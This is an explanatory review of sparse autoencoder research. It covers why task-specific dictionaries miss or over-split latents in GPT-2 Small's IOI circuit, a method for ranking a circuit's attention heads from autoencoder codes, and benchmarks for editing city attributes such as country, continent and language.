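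To test the explanation, Makelov and colleagues shortened the IO vectors directly. They subtracted a fraction α of the supervised vector for the indirect object from each activation,

$$a_\alpha = a - \alpha\,\text{io}_x$$

and trained dictionaries with 1,024 latents and λ = 0.2 on the results. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of IO names found fell and the share of S names found rose steadily. The subject's part of the activation was the same throughout, so the stronger IO signal must have been interfering with the learning of S latents.

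They used a toy model to test whether length alone is enough. Each artificial activation was the sum of two random 64-dimensional vectors, one from a set of long vectors and one from a set of short vectors, with average lengths matching those of the IO and S vectors of L10H0. They trained autoencoders with up to 2,048 latents over a wide range of penalties, batch sizes and learning rates. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, the dictionaries easily found a latent for every long vector but had more trouble with the short ones. At lower thresholds, the difference shrank and eventually disappeared.

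That last detail weakens the explanation, because in the real queries the S names were missing at a threshold of 0.5, where the toy model may show little or no effect. A difference in length can make the latents for the weaker attribute less precise, but something else about the real activations probably contributes to their near absence. The toy model has no name order or noise, and its vectors are random, whereas the real vectors for different subjects may resemble one another.

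Occlusion is easy to confuse with feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property stays off on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied toy models where a rare property occurs together with a common one. The rare property's latent took over part of the common property's direction, so the common property's latent responded only weakly when both were present. It turned off when the common property was also weaker than usual, at 0.75 instead of 1. Strength matters in both cases, but absorption affects when an existing latent is active, while occlusion determines whether the dictionary has a latent for the property at all. Absorption also seems unlikely to hide the S names, because a template fills the IO and S slots almost independently.

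### Name order in ten pieces

Name order has the opposite problem in the same queries. It has only two values, but the task dictionaries consistently used ten or more latents for it. Each was active on a small subset of the prompts with one order, and the subsets barely overlapped. Makelov and colleagues saw no clear meaning in them and called the effect over-splitting.

Feature splitting is common in sparse autoencoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as the replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones that together cover nearly the same inputs and hardly overlap. In the usual examples, each narrower latent has a clear meaning. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, a punctuation latent splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The order latents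 also fit the definition, but nobody has found a meaningful description of the narrower latents that ABB splits into.

The labelling method might be partly responsible. Suppose ten latents divide the ABB prompts evenly by the subject's name. Each would respond to about 22 names and have an F1 of only 0.18 for ABB. The best available label would combine ten of those names with the ABB order, giving a precision of 10/22, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. That is below the usual standard of 0.8, so latents that divide the prompts exactly by name could look meaningless. A search with longer lists of names would show whether this is happening.

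The second toy model, which has two clusters in 100 dimensions, shows that splitting can lower the loss even when there is nothing meaningful to split by. Makelov and colleagues compared the two latents a person would choose with 1,000 latents that had random directions. They searched for the best encoder strength and threshold for the two latents at each penalty λ, but adjusted only the scale of the random ones. The random dictionary still had a lower loss up to a λ of about 7, where the two latents were active on less than 2% of the examples.

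A rough calculation shows how latents for random directions can reduce the loss more than latents for clusters, by reconstructing part of each example's noise. The distance from the centre of the data to each cluster is 2, so at λ = 1 a latent pointing at the cluster reduces the loss by about (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25 on a typical example, or about 3.2 on average once the noise along that direction is included. The noise in any other direction usually has a size of around 1. But among 1,000 random directions, the one that best matches a particular example has a component of about 3.2, and a latent for it reduces the loss by about (3.2 − 0.5)² ≈ 7.3. These figures only indicate the scale, because the real encoder activates every latent above the threshold, not just the best one.

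Autoencoders with many latents, when trained on this data, learned solutions with many active latents. With only two latents, training reliably found the two clusters for λ between 1 and 3. This suggests that extra width causes some of the splitting, and *Tree SAE* (2026) also describes splitting as worse in larger dictionaries. In the queries of L10H0, though, narrower dictionaries found fewer of the names.

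### What causes the missing and split latents

The evidence is mostly against overfitting to the training prompts as a cause. S names were still missing when there were more prompts than combinations of attribute values. In the two-cluster model, the random directions didn't depend on any training set, and the comparison estimates the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain their advantage. For the real order latents, the above-chance similarity across random seeds and across training sets also counts against overfitting, though Makelov and colleagues give no figures for it. The comparison between seeds is less informative because two runs could overfit to the same prompts in the same way. Different training sets rule that out, but they may still share templates and names, so order latents that depend on particular names would recur in a new sample and still be just as tied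 to the template.

Another possibility is that people chose the wrong attributes. Makelov and colleagues point out that a two-valued attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's states, in which case splitting it would not be a failure. For name order, however, there is evidence that the model does use one shared direction. Their supervised dictionary had a separate vector for each name in each order, and they took the difference between the two orders for each name. These differences would point in unrelated directions if GPT-2 Small represented order differently for every name, but they were clearly more similar to the overall order direction than random vectors would be, including in the name movers' queries. The subject's name also has a causal effect in L10H0, so the lack of latents for it is a real gap.

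The training objective is the best-supported cause. Shortening the IO vectors changed which names the dictionary learned, and both toy models produce a version of the problem from data whose true structure is known. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also attributes splitting and absorption to optimising for reconstruction and sparsity. If the objective is responsible, web-text dictionaries should have similar problems. But Makelov and colleagues describe occlusion and over-splitting only in task dictionaries, so it is unknown whether narrow data make either one worse.

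It's also unclear whether the newer variants avoid these problems. Makelov describes the original evaluations as mostly exploratory and found much better editing with gated and TopK dictionaries. But a dictionary could have more than two order latents and still allow good editing of name order, because the experimenter may choose different latents for every prompt. If only one of ten order latents is active at a time, exchanging it for another can still change the order.

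### Which latents are artifacts

A latent for a single name isn't necessarily an artifact. In the name movers' outputs, a latent for IO = Mary represents the token the head is copying, and copying that token is the head's function. The template supplies only the list of names, not the variable. Latents for the subject's name in the duplicate-token heads also describe something those heads output. But these latents encode the name's identity, and the next stage depends far more on the repeated name's position than on its identity, so they are a poor guide to how the model finds the answer.

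Latents that fire when the indirect object comes first are harder to classify. They match the variable that the S-inhibition heads pass on, but they could equally be detecting token positions, which the templates never vary independently of name order. A latent should be called a position artifact only if it still tracks token position when the names are moved.

The latents that split ABB or BAB into pieces are the most likely to be artifacts. The model appears to use a shared direction for order, and a sparsity penalty can split that direction this way from noise alone. Conjunction latents, which respond to a particular subject in a particular order, are probably artifacts too, because the names and the order contribute almost additively to the activations and merging them lowers the penalty. Swapping such latents may still change the answer correctly, because their directions contain part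 of the real order signal.

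## Finding the heads that do a task from a small dictionary

Experimenters can also use a task dictionary to find which attention heads take part in a task, without editing any names. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained an autoencoder on just ten prompts and used its latents to rank a model's heads. The ranking matched the known IOI circuit better than three established methods and took seconds to compute. But a head can rank high just because its output varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so a good ranking doesn't show that the latents represent the task's variables.

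### Solvable and unsolvable prompts

For each of three tasks, O'Neill and Bui wrote 250 prompts that the model can complete and 250 near-copies with no correct answer.

| Task | Solvable prompt | Change in the unsolvable copy |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" | A third name, Andrej, replaces the second "Elon" |
| Greater-than | "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" | The last number is 19, so the war would end before it began |
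| Docstring | A Python function with the arguments page, names and size, whose description has covered page and names and should continue with size | The description covers arguments that the function doesn't have |

Heads that handle grammar or general meaning should have similar outputs on both sets, while heads that do the task should not. The first two tasks use GPT-2 Small, and the docstring task uses a smaller, attention-only model with four layers.

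### From head outputs to a ranking

The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on all 500 prompts and save what each head adds to the residual stream, which is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Average these vectors over the token positions, so that each prompt gives 144 vectors, one per head.
2. Train a single L1 autoencoder on the vectors from five solvable and five unsolvable prompts, 1,440 vectors in all. The main setting is 200 latents with λ = 0.02.
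3. Encode the vectors from all 500 prompts, and replace each one with the number of its most active latent. This number is the head's code for that prompt.
4. For each head $h$, collect the set $P_h$ of codes that occur on solvable prompts and the set $N_h$ of codes that occur on unsolvable ones. Count the codes that occur only on solvable prompts:

$$u_h = |P_h \setminus N_h|$$

5. Convert the counts to scores that add up to 1, and predict that a head belongs to the circuit if its score is above a threshold θ:

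$$s_h = \frac{e^{u_h}}{\sum_{h'} e^{u_{h'}}}$$

Unlike the dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues trained, this one is shared by all the heads and has fewer latents than the activations have dimensions. O'Neill and Bui found that such narrow dictionaries worked best, and they think of the autoencoder as a way to compress the activations. Averaging over positions also loses information. If a head writes a signal only at the final token of a 16-token prompt, averaging reduces the signal to a sixteenth of its size.

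Here is a small example with two heads and four prompts. Head A is an S-inhibition head, and head B copies the previous token.

| Names in the prompt | Type | Code of head A | Code of head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | solvable | 12 | 8 |
| Alice, Tom, Tom | solvable | 47 | 21 |
| Mary, John, Peter | unsolvable | 3 | 8 |
| Alice, Tom, Peter | unsolvable | 3 | 21 |

On the first prompt, head A might have latent 12 active at 0.9 and latent 60 at 0.4. Its code is then 12, and the method ignores latent 60. Head A has two codes that occur only on solvable prompts, 12 and 47, so its count is 2. Both of head B's codes also occur on unsolvable prompts, so its count is 0. Head A's score is $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$ and head B's is 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only head A.

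O'Neill and Bui also tried an "edge-level" version, which counts pairs of codes. In the example, code 12 in head A and code 8 in head B occur together only on a solvable prompt, as do codes 47 and 21, so the two heads have a count of 2. The method keeps the pairs of heads with the highest counts and ranks each head by how many of those pairs include it. Head B gets credit here for being paired with head A. In a full model, head A would have a high count with almost any other head, but head B would have one only with heads like A.

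### Scores against earlier methods

O'Neill and Bui compared their rankings with three earlier methods. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time and removing it if the result barely changes. HISP ranks heads by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the result is to each head. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without losing accuracy.

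The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the earlier methods, the table shows the better of the results from two kinds of ablation.

| Task and version | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing | Codes, tuned | Codes, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
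| IOI, single heads | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.853 |
| Greater-than, single heads | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| Docstring, single heads | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.945 | 0.915 |
| IOI, edge-level | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.863 | 0.840 |
| Greater-than, edge-level | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.963 | 0.856 |
| Docstring, edge-level | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.974 | 0.914 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the tuning chose the settings that scored best against the known circuit, which nobody would have for a new task. With fixed settings, the codes clearly beat the other methods at finding single heads for IOI. Their lead on greater-than is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.058), and they do worse than ACDC and subnetwork probing on docstrings. The edge-level rows are harder to interpret, because the code method still ends by classifying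 heads, while ACDC removes connections.

A method with a high AUC can also select many wrong heads. O'Neill and Bui selected 40 heads for IOI, but the known circuit has 26, so at most 65% of the heads they selected can belong to it. For greater-than, they selected 29 heads, while the known circuit has nine. Again, they chose the threshold that agreed best with the known circuit.

Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the known circuits. The docstring ranking leaves out two heads that the original manual analysis included, and later work with ACDC also found them irrelevant. On IOI, the codes identified two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which suppress the name that the other name movers copy. ACDC found these only with a threshold so low that it also included many irrelevant heads.

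The selected heads can do most of the task without the others. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from prompts where the subject's name was different, the 40 selected IOI heads gave a logit difference of 3.62. The full model gave 3.55 and the known circuit 4.11, while random sets of 40 other heads averaged about −2. The selected set is therefore sufficient, but it could still include a dozen heads that contribute nothing.

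A fourth test used repeated sequences of random tokens, a task with no known circuit to compare with. O'Neill and Bui needed 12 to 15 heads to reproduce the predictions of a two-layer model with eight heads. If that means eight heads per layer, they needed nearly all of the model's 16 heads.

The code method is much faster than ACDC, which takes several hours on GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and Bui say in one place that their whole process takes less than 15 seconds, and in another that it takes under three. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it took less than a minute. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, is comparably fast because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. But the heads it selected did no better than the code method's at any threshold on IOI or greater-than, and sometimes did worse.

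### Sensitivity to examples and latents

Training the autoencoder on more than about ten prompts made the ranking worse for IOI and greater-than, and made little difference for docstrings. Counting the codes is a separate step, for which ten prompts were enough on IOI and docstrings, but greater-than needed all 500.

The number of latents mattered less. O'Neill and Bui searched between 128 and 2,048 latents and got the best results with 379 for IOI, 246 for greater-than and 270 for docstrings. Scores for IOI and docstrings hardly changed with the number of latents. The effect on greater-than is unclear, because they describe a slight decline with larger dictionaries in one place and lower scores with small ones in another.

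The best thresholds are tiny because the scores are exponentials of the counts. The threshold for IOI is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, or $e^{-35}$, so if one head has a clear lead, it keeps every head with up to about 35 fewer codes than the leader. The same calculation gives 34 for greater-than and 16 for docstrings. O'Neill and Bui suggest that one threshold might work for any circuit, because those for IOI and greater-than are so similar. That seems optimistic, since the counts depend on the number of prompts and latents.

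They also checked whether an autoencoder is necessary by trying a simpler method. They averaged each head's output over the solvable prompts and over the unsolvable ones, then ranked the heads by the length of the difference between the two averages. With ten prompts, this did worse than the codes. With about 500, it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, close to the codes' 0.85 and 0.83. The codes also need 500 prompts on greater-than, so the autoencoder seems to add very little there. It has a clearer advantage on IOI, where it needs far fewer prompts, and on docstrings, where the simpler method got worse with more data.

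### Why a head can have many codes

A head gets a high count if it has many different codes on solvable prompts. It doesn't have to distinguish the two sets of prompts well. Suppose a head always has code 12 on solvable prompts and code 3 on unsolvable ones. It separates them perfectly, but its count is only 1. Now suppose another head has 100 equally common codes that have nothing to do with whether a prompt is solvable. With 250 prompts of each type, the expected number of codes that occur only on solvable prompts is

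$$100 \times (1 - 0.99^{250}) \times 0.99^{250} \approx 7$$

so this head ranks higher.

O'Neill and Bui anticipated the problem and tried dividing each count by the head's total number of codes. The perfect head would then score 1/2 and the other about 0.07. But this slightly lowered the AUC on IOI and docstrings and raised it only a little on greater-than. So the ranking probably works partly because of the variety of a head's codes. On templated prompts, a head that copies names will have more varied outputs than one that handles punctuation.

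Some evidence suggests that variety isn't the whole explanation. O'Neill and Bui also subtracted the number of codes unique to unsolvable prompts, which should cancel most of the chance effect. The heads with a large difference still tended to be in the known circuit.

They also got perfect scores on four small transformers whose true circuits were known for certain, because a compiler had produced the weights from a program. But for the unsolvable examples, they set the activations of the circuit's components to zero and added noise to the others, which built the difference that the method looks for into the data.

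### Differences in wording

Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts can produce codes that occur on only one set. In all three tasks, the solvable prompts contain a repetition that the unsolvable copies lack: the subject's name in IOI, the century in greater-than and the argument names in docstrings. A head that responds to any repeated word could therefore have a high count on every task. This is fine for IOI, because detecting the repeated name is part of the mechanism. In greater-than, though, the answer depends on the last two digits of the starting year, not the repeated century.

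O'Neill and Bui tested five kinds of unsolvable or contrasting prompts for greater-than. Prompts that end in an earlier century, such as "from the year 1523 to the year 14", worked best. Prompts whose starting year ends in 01, such as 1501, did worse, and unrelated sentences did much worse. O'Neill and Bui attribute the 1501 result to the circuit still being active, since the model still has to find a larger number. But these prompts also still repeat the century, which could explain the result equally well. A better control would be a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1599 to the year 15", which repeats the century but has no valid two-digit answer.

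Even the range of centuries could matter. O'Neill and Bui draw the starting century from 12 to 18, so the solvable prompts end in 12 to 18 and the unsolvable ones in 11 to 17. Only solvable prompts can end in 18, so a head whose output depends on the last token could get an extra code for that reason alone.

When O'Neill and Bui trained a dictionary with 100 latents on greater-than prompts, the latent activations separated almost perfectly by century, but the pattern by year was much noisier. They note that this is odd, because the year matters more for the answer. So the dictionary can find many of the right heads even though its latents seem to respond mostly to the century, a different slot in the template.

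The IOI dictionaries are also unlikely to have a latent for each name. Five solvable training prompts contain at most ten different names, so most names in a large test set would have to share latents with others. This sharing doesn't matter for finding heads as long as the codes still differ between the two sets, though it would matter a great deal for changing one name to another, such as Mary to Mike.

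Finally, a head's output can change without affecting the answer. If the name movers in layer 9 behave differently on unsolvable prompts, later heads that read their output may also behave differently, even if the model doesn't use the result. On the greater-than task, O'Neill and Bui found several heads in layers 10 and 11 that earlier work had not included in the circuit, and they leave open whether these heads do anything useful.

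### Work since 2024

Later papers still cite the method, including *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), but there is little sign that anyone has used the codes to find heads for a new task. Other researchers have mostly chosen latents by their causal effects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* builds circuits from individual latents instead of whole heads. O'Neill and Bui consider it the closest work to their own, but object that it requires an autoencoder trained on millions of activations. But people can inspect its latents, and removing those that a person judged irrelevant made a classifier generalise better.

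The most similar later experiment is in *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned small models to turn templated English requests into database queries and trained TopK autoencoders on their activations on those requests. The researchers looked for the latents that mattered most to the output and traced them back to heads. In their three main cases, all on a two-layer model, the selected components recovered 81% to 88% of the accuracy when everything else was set to zero.

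The selection included nine or ten of the first layer's 16 heads, so it was not very specific. Harrasse and colleagues also compared it with the heads found by edge attribution patching. In the first layer, the selected heads overlapped with those heads more than random heads did in three of four cases (87.5% against 53% in one of them). In the fourth case, the overlap was slightly lower than for random heads, at 70% against 75%.

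*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows that skipping ablation is risky, though O'Neill and Bui present not needing it as an advantage of their method. Xu grouped heads that tended to focus on the same inputs, then ablated each group. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, this damaged predictions more than ablating random heads did. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its components, one group was statistically well above chance, but ablating it improved predictions. O'Neill and Bui did ablate whole sets of heads, but they did not test the unexplained late heads in the greater-than task one at a time.

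## Entity-attribute prompts, where one name fixes every attribute

An experimenter can change one attribute at a time in IOI templates, but not in prompts about cities. Replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" changes the country, continent and language at once. The cities in *RAVEL*, the set of entity prompts by Huang and colleagues, cover 6 continents, 158 countries and 159 languages. These values could form about 150,000 combinations, but the 3,552 cities have far fewer than 3,552 of them because most cities in a country share all three values.

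No published work seems to compare a dictionary trained only on templated entity prompts with a matched dictionary trained on web text. The closest evidence comes from an autoencoder trained on Wikipedia sentences that mention the entities, and from web-text dictionaries tested on RAVEL's prompts.

### Scoring a dictionary with one latent per city

To test a dictionary on RAVEL, an experimenter first chooses a set of latents for one attribute, say the continent. They run the model on a prompt about Paris, give the chosen latents the values they have on a prompt about Tokyo, and insert the edited reconstruction into the model. Huang and colleagues measure two things:

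- Cause is the share of prompts asking for the continent on which the model now gives Tokyo's continent, Asia.
- Isolation is the share of prompts asking for something else on which the model still gives the answer for Paris, such as French. It is an average over the other attributes.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac12(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

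Now take a dictionary with one latent per city. Let $v_E$ be what city $E$ adds to the average activation at the last token of its name. The city's latent has direction $v_E/\|v_E\|$ and activates with strength $\|v_E\|$, so the reconstruction is exact with a single active latent. With the same decoder bias, the L1 penalty is also as low as possible, because splitting $v_E$ between several latents can't reduce it. The encoder can also separate the cities. If all the vectors have the same length, $v_{\text{Paris}}$ has a larger dot product with itself than with any other city's vector, so a threshold between that value and the next largest leaves only the Paris latent active.

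But this dictionary is useless for editing one attribute at a time. Exchanging the Paris latent for the Tokyo latent changes the continent to Asia, as intended, but also changes the language to Japanese and the country to Japan. Cause is 1 and isolation is 0, so the score is 0.5. An edit that does nothing also scores 0.5, with a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, similarly warns that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent and still provide no insight into the model.

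These scores hold only if the two cities differ in every attribute. If the source city is Madrid instead of Tokyo, the right continent is Europe whatever the edit does. Useless edits score well above 0.5 on test sets with many such pairs.

### What shared values offer a narrow dictionary

A dictionary with fewer latents than cities can't give each city its own latent, so it has to use values that several cities share. Nine cities are enough to show how this could help:

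| | Europe | Africa | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | London | Lagos | Toronto |
| French | Paris | Dakar | Montreal |
| Spanish | Madrid | Malabo | Mexico City |

Suppose there are nine cities, and each city's vector is the sum of a continent part and a language part, which are at right angles and each have length 1. Using one latent per city takes nine latents and gives an L1 penalty of √2 per prompt. Using separate latents for continents and languages takes only six, but the penalty is 2. The L1 penalty therefore favours one latent per city when nine or more are available. With six, seven or eight, there are too few for one per city, but separate continent and language latents can still reconstruct all nine cities exactly.

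This works because the table has a city in every cell. Country and continent can't form such a table, since a city's country determines its continent. If both parts again have length 1, representing RAVEL's 158 countries and 6 continents separately takes 164 latents and has a penalty of 2. Combining each country with its continent takes 158 latents and has a penalty of √2. Merging therefore lowers the penalty and saves latents, whereas merging a name with the order in IOI prompts lowers the penalty but takes more latents. A dictionary that is too narrow to memorise cities could therefore still merge country and continent. Separate continent latents save space only when there are too few latents for all the countries.

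Web text may be better than city templates in this respect. An article about trade can mention Asia without naming a country, so a latent for Asia is useful there. In a template, the city's name fixes both the country and the continent, so Asia never occurs at that position without an Asian country.

A latent for Asia may still be inactive for cities in India because of feature absorption. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the dictionary has one latent for India and another for "Asia except India". To change Mumbai's continent to Europe, an experimenter would then have to remove the India latent, which also changes the country. Both kinds of training text encourage this absorption, which directly lowers isolation.

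### An autoencoder trained on sentences about entities

Huang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set. They took activations from the residual stream of Llama2-7B at a chosen layer, at the last token of the entity's name. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents for 4,096-dimensional activations. This data is narrower than ordinary web text because it always concerns the same kind of entity at the same kind of token. But the sentences vary freely, so the autoencoders are not task dictionaries in the sense used for IOI.

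The tests used two splits of RAVEL's own prompts. One held out half of the entities for development and testing, and the other held out half of the templates. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 cities and 90 city templates that the model handled best, so the split by entity leaves about 400 cities for training. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has more than enough to represent each training city with its own latent.

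To choose the latents for an attribute, they trained a linear classifier to predict its value from the latents, with an L1 penalty so that it would rely on few of them. They chose principal components the same way. The other methods in their comparison learn from labels more directly:

- An adversarial probe finds a subspace that a linear classifier needs in order to read the attribute.
- A mask over neurons selects individual coordinates of the activation by their effect on the model's answer.
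- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions by their effect on the answer. If these directions are at right angles, have length 1 and form the rows of a matrix $W$, the edit is $a_{\text{edit}} = a + W^\top W(a' - a)$, where $a$ and $a'$ are the activations for the original and the source city.
- The multi-task versions of the mask and of DAS are also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

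The table gives disentanglement scores in percent, averaged over all five entity types.

| Method | Held-out entities | Held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
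| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole activation is the practical counterpart of exchanging one latent per city. It scores below 50% because cause and isolation add up to only about 81%, so roughly a fifth or more of the answers matched neither the original entity nor the source. This may be because the model also uses other tokens, such as the first part of a long name.

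The autoencoder did better than principal components, which shows that its directions were more useful under the same selection method. It did worse than every method trained on the effects of edits. The results for individual city attributes, with held-out cities, show how it failed:

| Attribute edited | Autoencoder, cause | Autoencoder, isolation | Multi-task DAS, cause | Multi-task DAS, isolation |
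|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

The edits for continent and language did very little, while the edit for country usually worked but changed most of the other answers too. All three average scores are between 48% and 55%, close to the score for exchanging nothing or everything. Multi-task DAS scored between 69% and 81% on the same attributes, so the model's activations allow a better separation than the autoencoder found.

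The country result is also some evidence against pure memorisation. The autoencoder's training sentences were chosen for other cities, so a dictionary made only of latents for those cities would have had none for a new city. Yet exchanging the selected latents gave the right country 70% of the time. At least some latents must therefore respond to properties that cities share, even if they don't isolate the country.

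This test doesn't show what a well-tuned entity dictionary can do. Huang and colleagues used one dictionary width, and their published loss weights reconstruction and the sparsity penalty equally. They also note that an imperfect reconstruction makes the edit less faithful to the model, whereas the other methods rotate the activation or select its coordinates without losing information.

Some attributes are hard to separate with any method. Even with multi-task training, DAS directions for country also changed the language, and those for language also changed the country. Language and continent were easier to separate, as one might expect from the table of nine cities. But latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, although they are the least correlated of the pairs Huang and colleagues discuss, so correlation can't be the only obstacle. Another may be that both are numbers of degrees.

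### Labels that follow the name

Because a name fixes every attribute, labels can mislead the person who chooses the latents. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read attributes directly from Llama2-7B's activations in layer 7, and their accuracy depended heavily on what they held out:

| Attribute | Known names, new templates | New names |
|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 100% | 96% |
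| City's country | 100% | 78% |
| City's language | 100% | 60% |
| City's longitude | 100% | 13% |
| Nobel laureate's birth year | 100% | 1% |

If a classifier can predict a laureate's birth year for every known name but almost no new one, it has presumably learned to recognise the people. The same can happen with latents. If a dictionary has one latent per city, a classifier can predict "Europe" perfectly by giving every European city's latent a positive weight. Those latents would predict the continent on any new template, but exchanging them would change every attribute of the city, not just the continent.

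Later studies choose latents by what they do to the answer instead. They use a mask with one trainable number $m_j$ for each latent, and mix the latent's values on the original and the source prompt:

$$f_j^{\text{edit}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\big)\, f_j + \sigma(m_j/T)\, f'_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts each $m_j$ so that the edited model gives the right answers, and gradually lowers $T$ until each latent is either exchanged or left alone. The labels train only the mask, not the dictionary. The test is generous to the autoencoder because the mask can select any number of latents, whether or not a person could interpret them. But the mask can't separate two attributes if every latent combines them.

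### Web-text dictionaries in GPT-2 Small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used such masks to test four publicly available dictionaries trained on general text. One was a TopK dictionary from OpenAI, and another was a standard L1 dictionary by Joseph Bloom. The other two came from Apollo Research, which had trained them "end to end" so that the reconstruction would preserve the model's predictions.

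GPT-2 Small knows little geography. Even with five solved examples in every prompt, only 40 cities were left after Chaudhary and Geiger removed those whose country or continent the model didn't know and those whose names took more than one token. They paired every city with every city, including itself, which gave 1,600 edits of the country and 1,600 of the continent. The score is the average of the country and continent accuracies after the edit. At layer 1 the results were, in percent:

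| Method | Score, editing country | Score, editing continent | Correct countries after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| OpenAI, TopK | 73 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom, L1 | 43 | 45 | 56 |
| Apollo, end to end | 54 | 52 | 67 |
| Apollo, end to end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 1 |

Much of the failure of Bloom's dictionary came from its reconstruction, which destroyed almost half of the model's knowledge about countries before any latents were exchanged, as the last column shows. The last row is hard to understand, since the model gave the right country 1% of the time after plain reconstruction but 86% of the time after the country edit. At layer 5, OpenAI's dictionary scored 70 on both edits and Bloom's scored 64 and 62, compared with 73 and 72 for neurons.

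OpenAI's dictionary roughly matches the neurons, but the neurons themselves probably do little to separate country from continent. When the mask had to change the country and keep the continent, it exchanged 89% of the neurons at layer 1, and the country was right 96% of the time and the continent 46%. When it had to change the continent and keep the country, it exchanged only 12% of the neurons, and the country was right 97% of the time and the continent 48%. One would expect this pattern if nearly half of the pairs came from the same continent. If 46% did, exchanging every neuron to change the country would score (100 + 46)/2 = 73, and so would exchanging no neurons to change the continent. OpenAI's dictionary shows nearly the same pattern, with continent accuracies of 51% and 49%, so a score of 73 doesn't show that it separates country from continent.

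The DAS result looks much better, and Chaudhary and Geiger take it to show that GPT-2 Small has separate subspaces for the two attributes. But the test pairs came from the same 40 cities as the training pairs, and a subspace trained on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations has a lot of freedom to fit 40 particular cities. The ceiling DAS sets could be lower for new cities.

### Larger models and other autoencoders

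Mueller and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger models in their interpretability benchmark, MIB. They used the GemmaScope and LlamaScope autoencoders, which were also trained on general text, and chose latents with a mask. Half of the source prompts asked for a different attribute from the original prompt, and the other half were Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the source city. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the expected answer at the best layer, listing Gemma-2 2B first and Llama-3.1 8B second.

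| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Mask over principal components | 70 / 74 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Replacing the whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

In Llama-3.1, the SAE latents did worse than neurons on every attribute. In Gemma-2, the latents were one point ahead on continent and language but nine points behind on country, where they did no better than replacing the whole activation. Only the continent edits clearly beat that baseline in both models. The masks over latents and neurons used the same labels, so better labelling can't explain the neurons' lead. Mueller and colleagues found a similar ranking on multiple-choice questions, although they did not exhaustively tune any method.

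All the methods in the table except the whole-activation baseline select coordinates or linear directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that entries using non-linear functions during training substantially improved results on MIB's tests of causal variables. A standard autoencoder's decoder can only add up fixed directions, so if the model represents some attributes non-linearly, neither narrower training text nor a better choice of latents would fully solve the problem.

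For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven variants, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order. Their RAVEL test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A multi-task mask selects the latents after training on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and the score comes from another 3,000 examples. To set a ceiling, they used labels to train new directions and a mask together, which scored 0.87. This training made ten passes over the examples, compared with two for the autoencoders' masks, because it had more parameters to fit.

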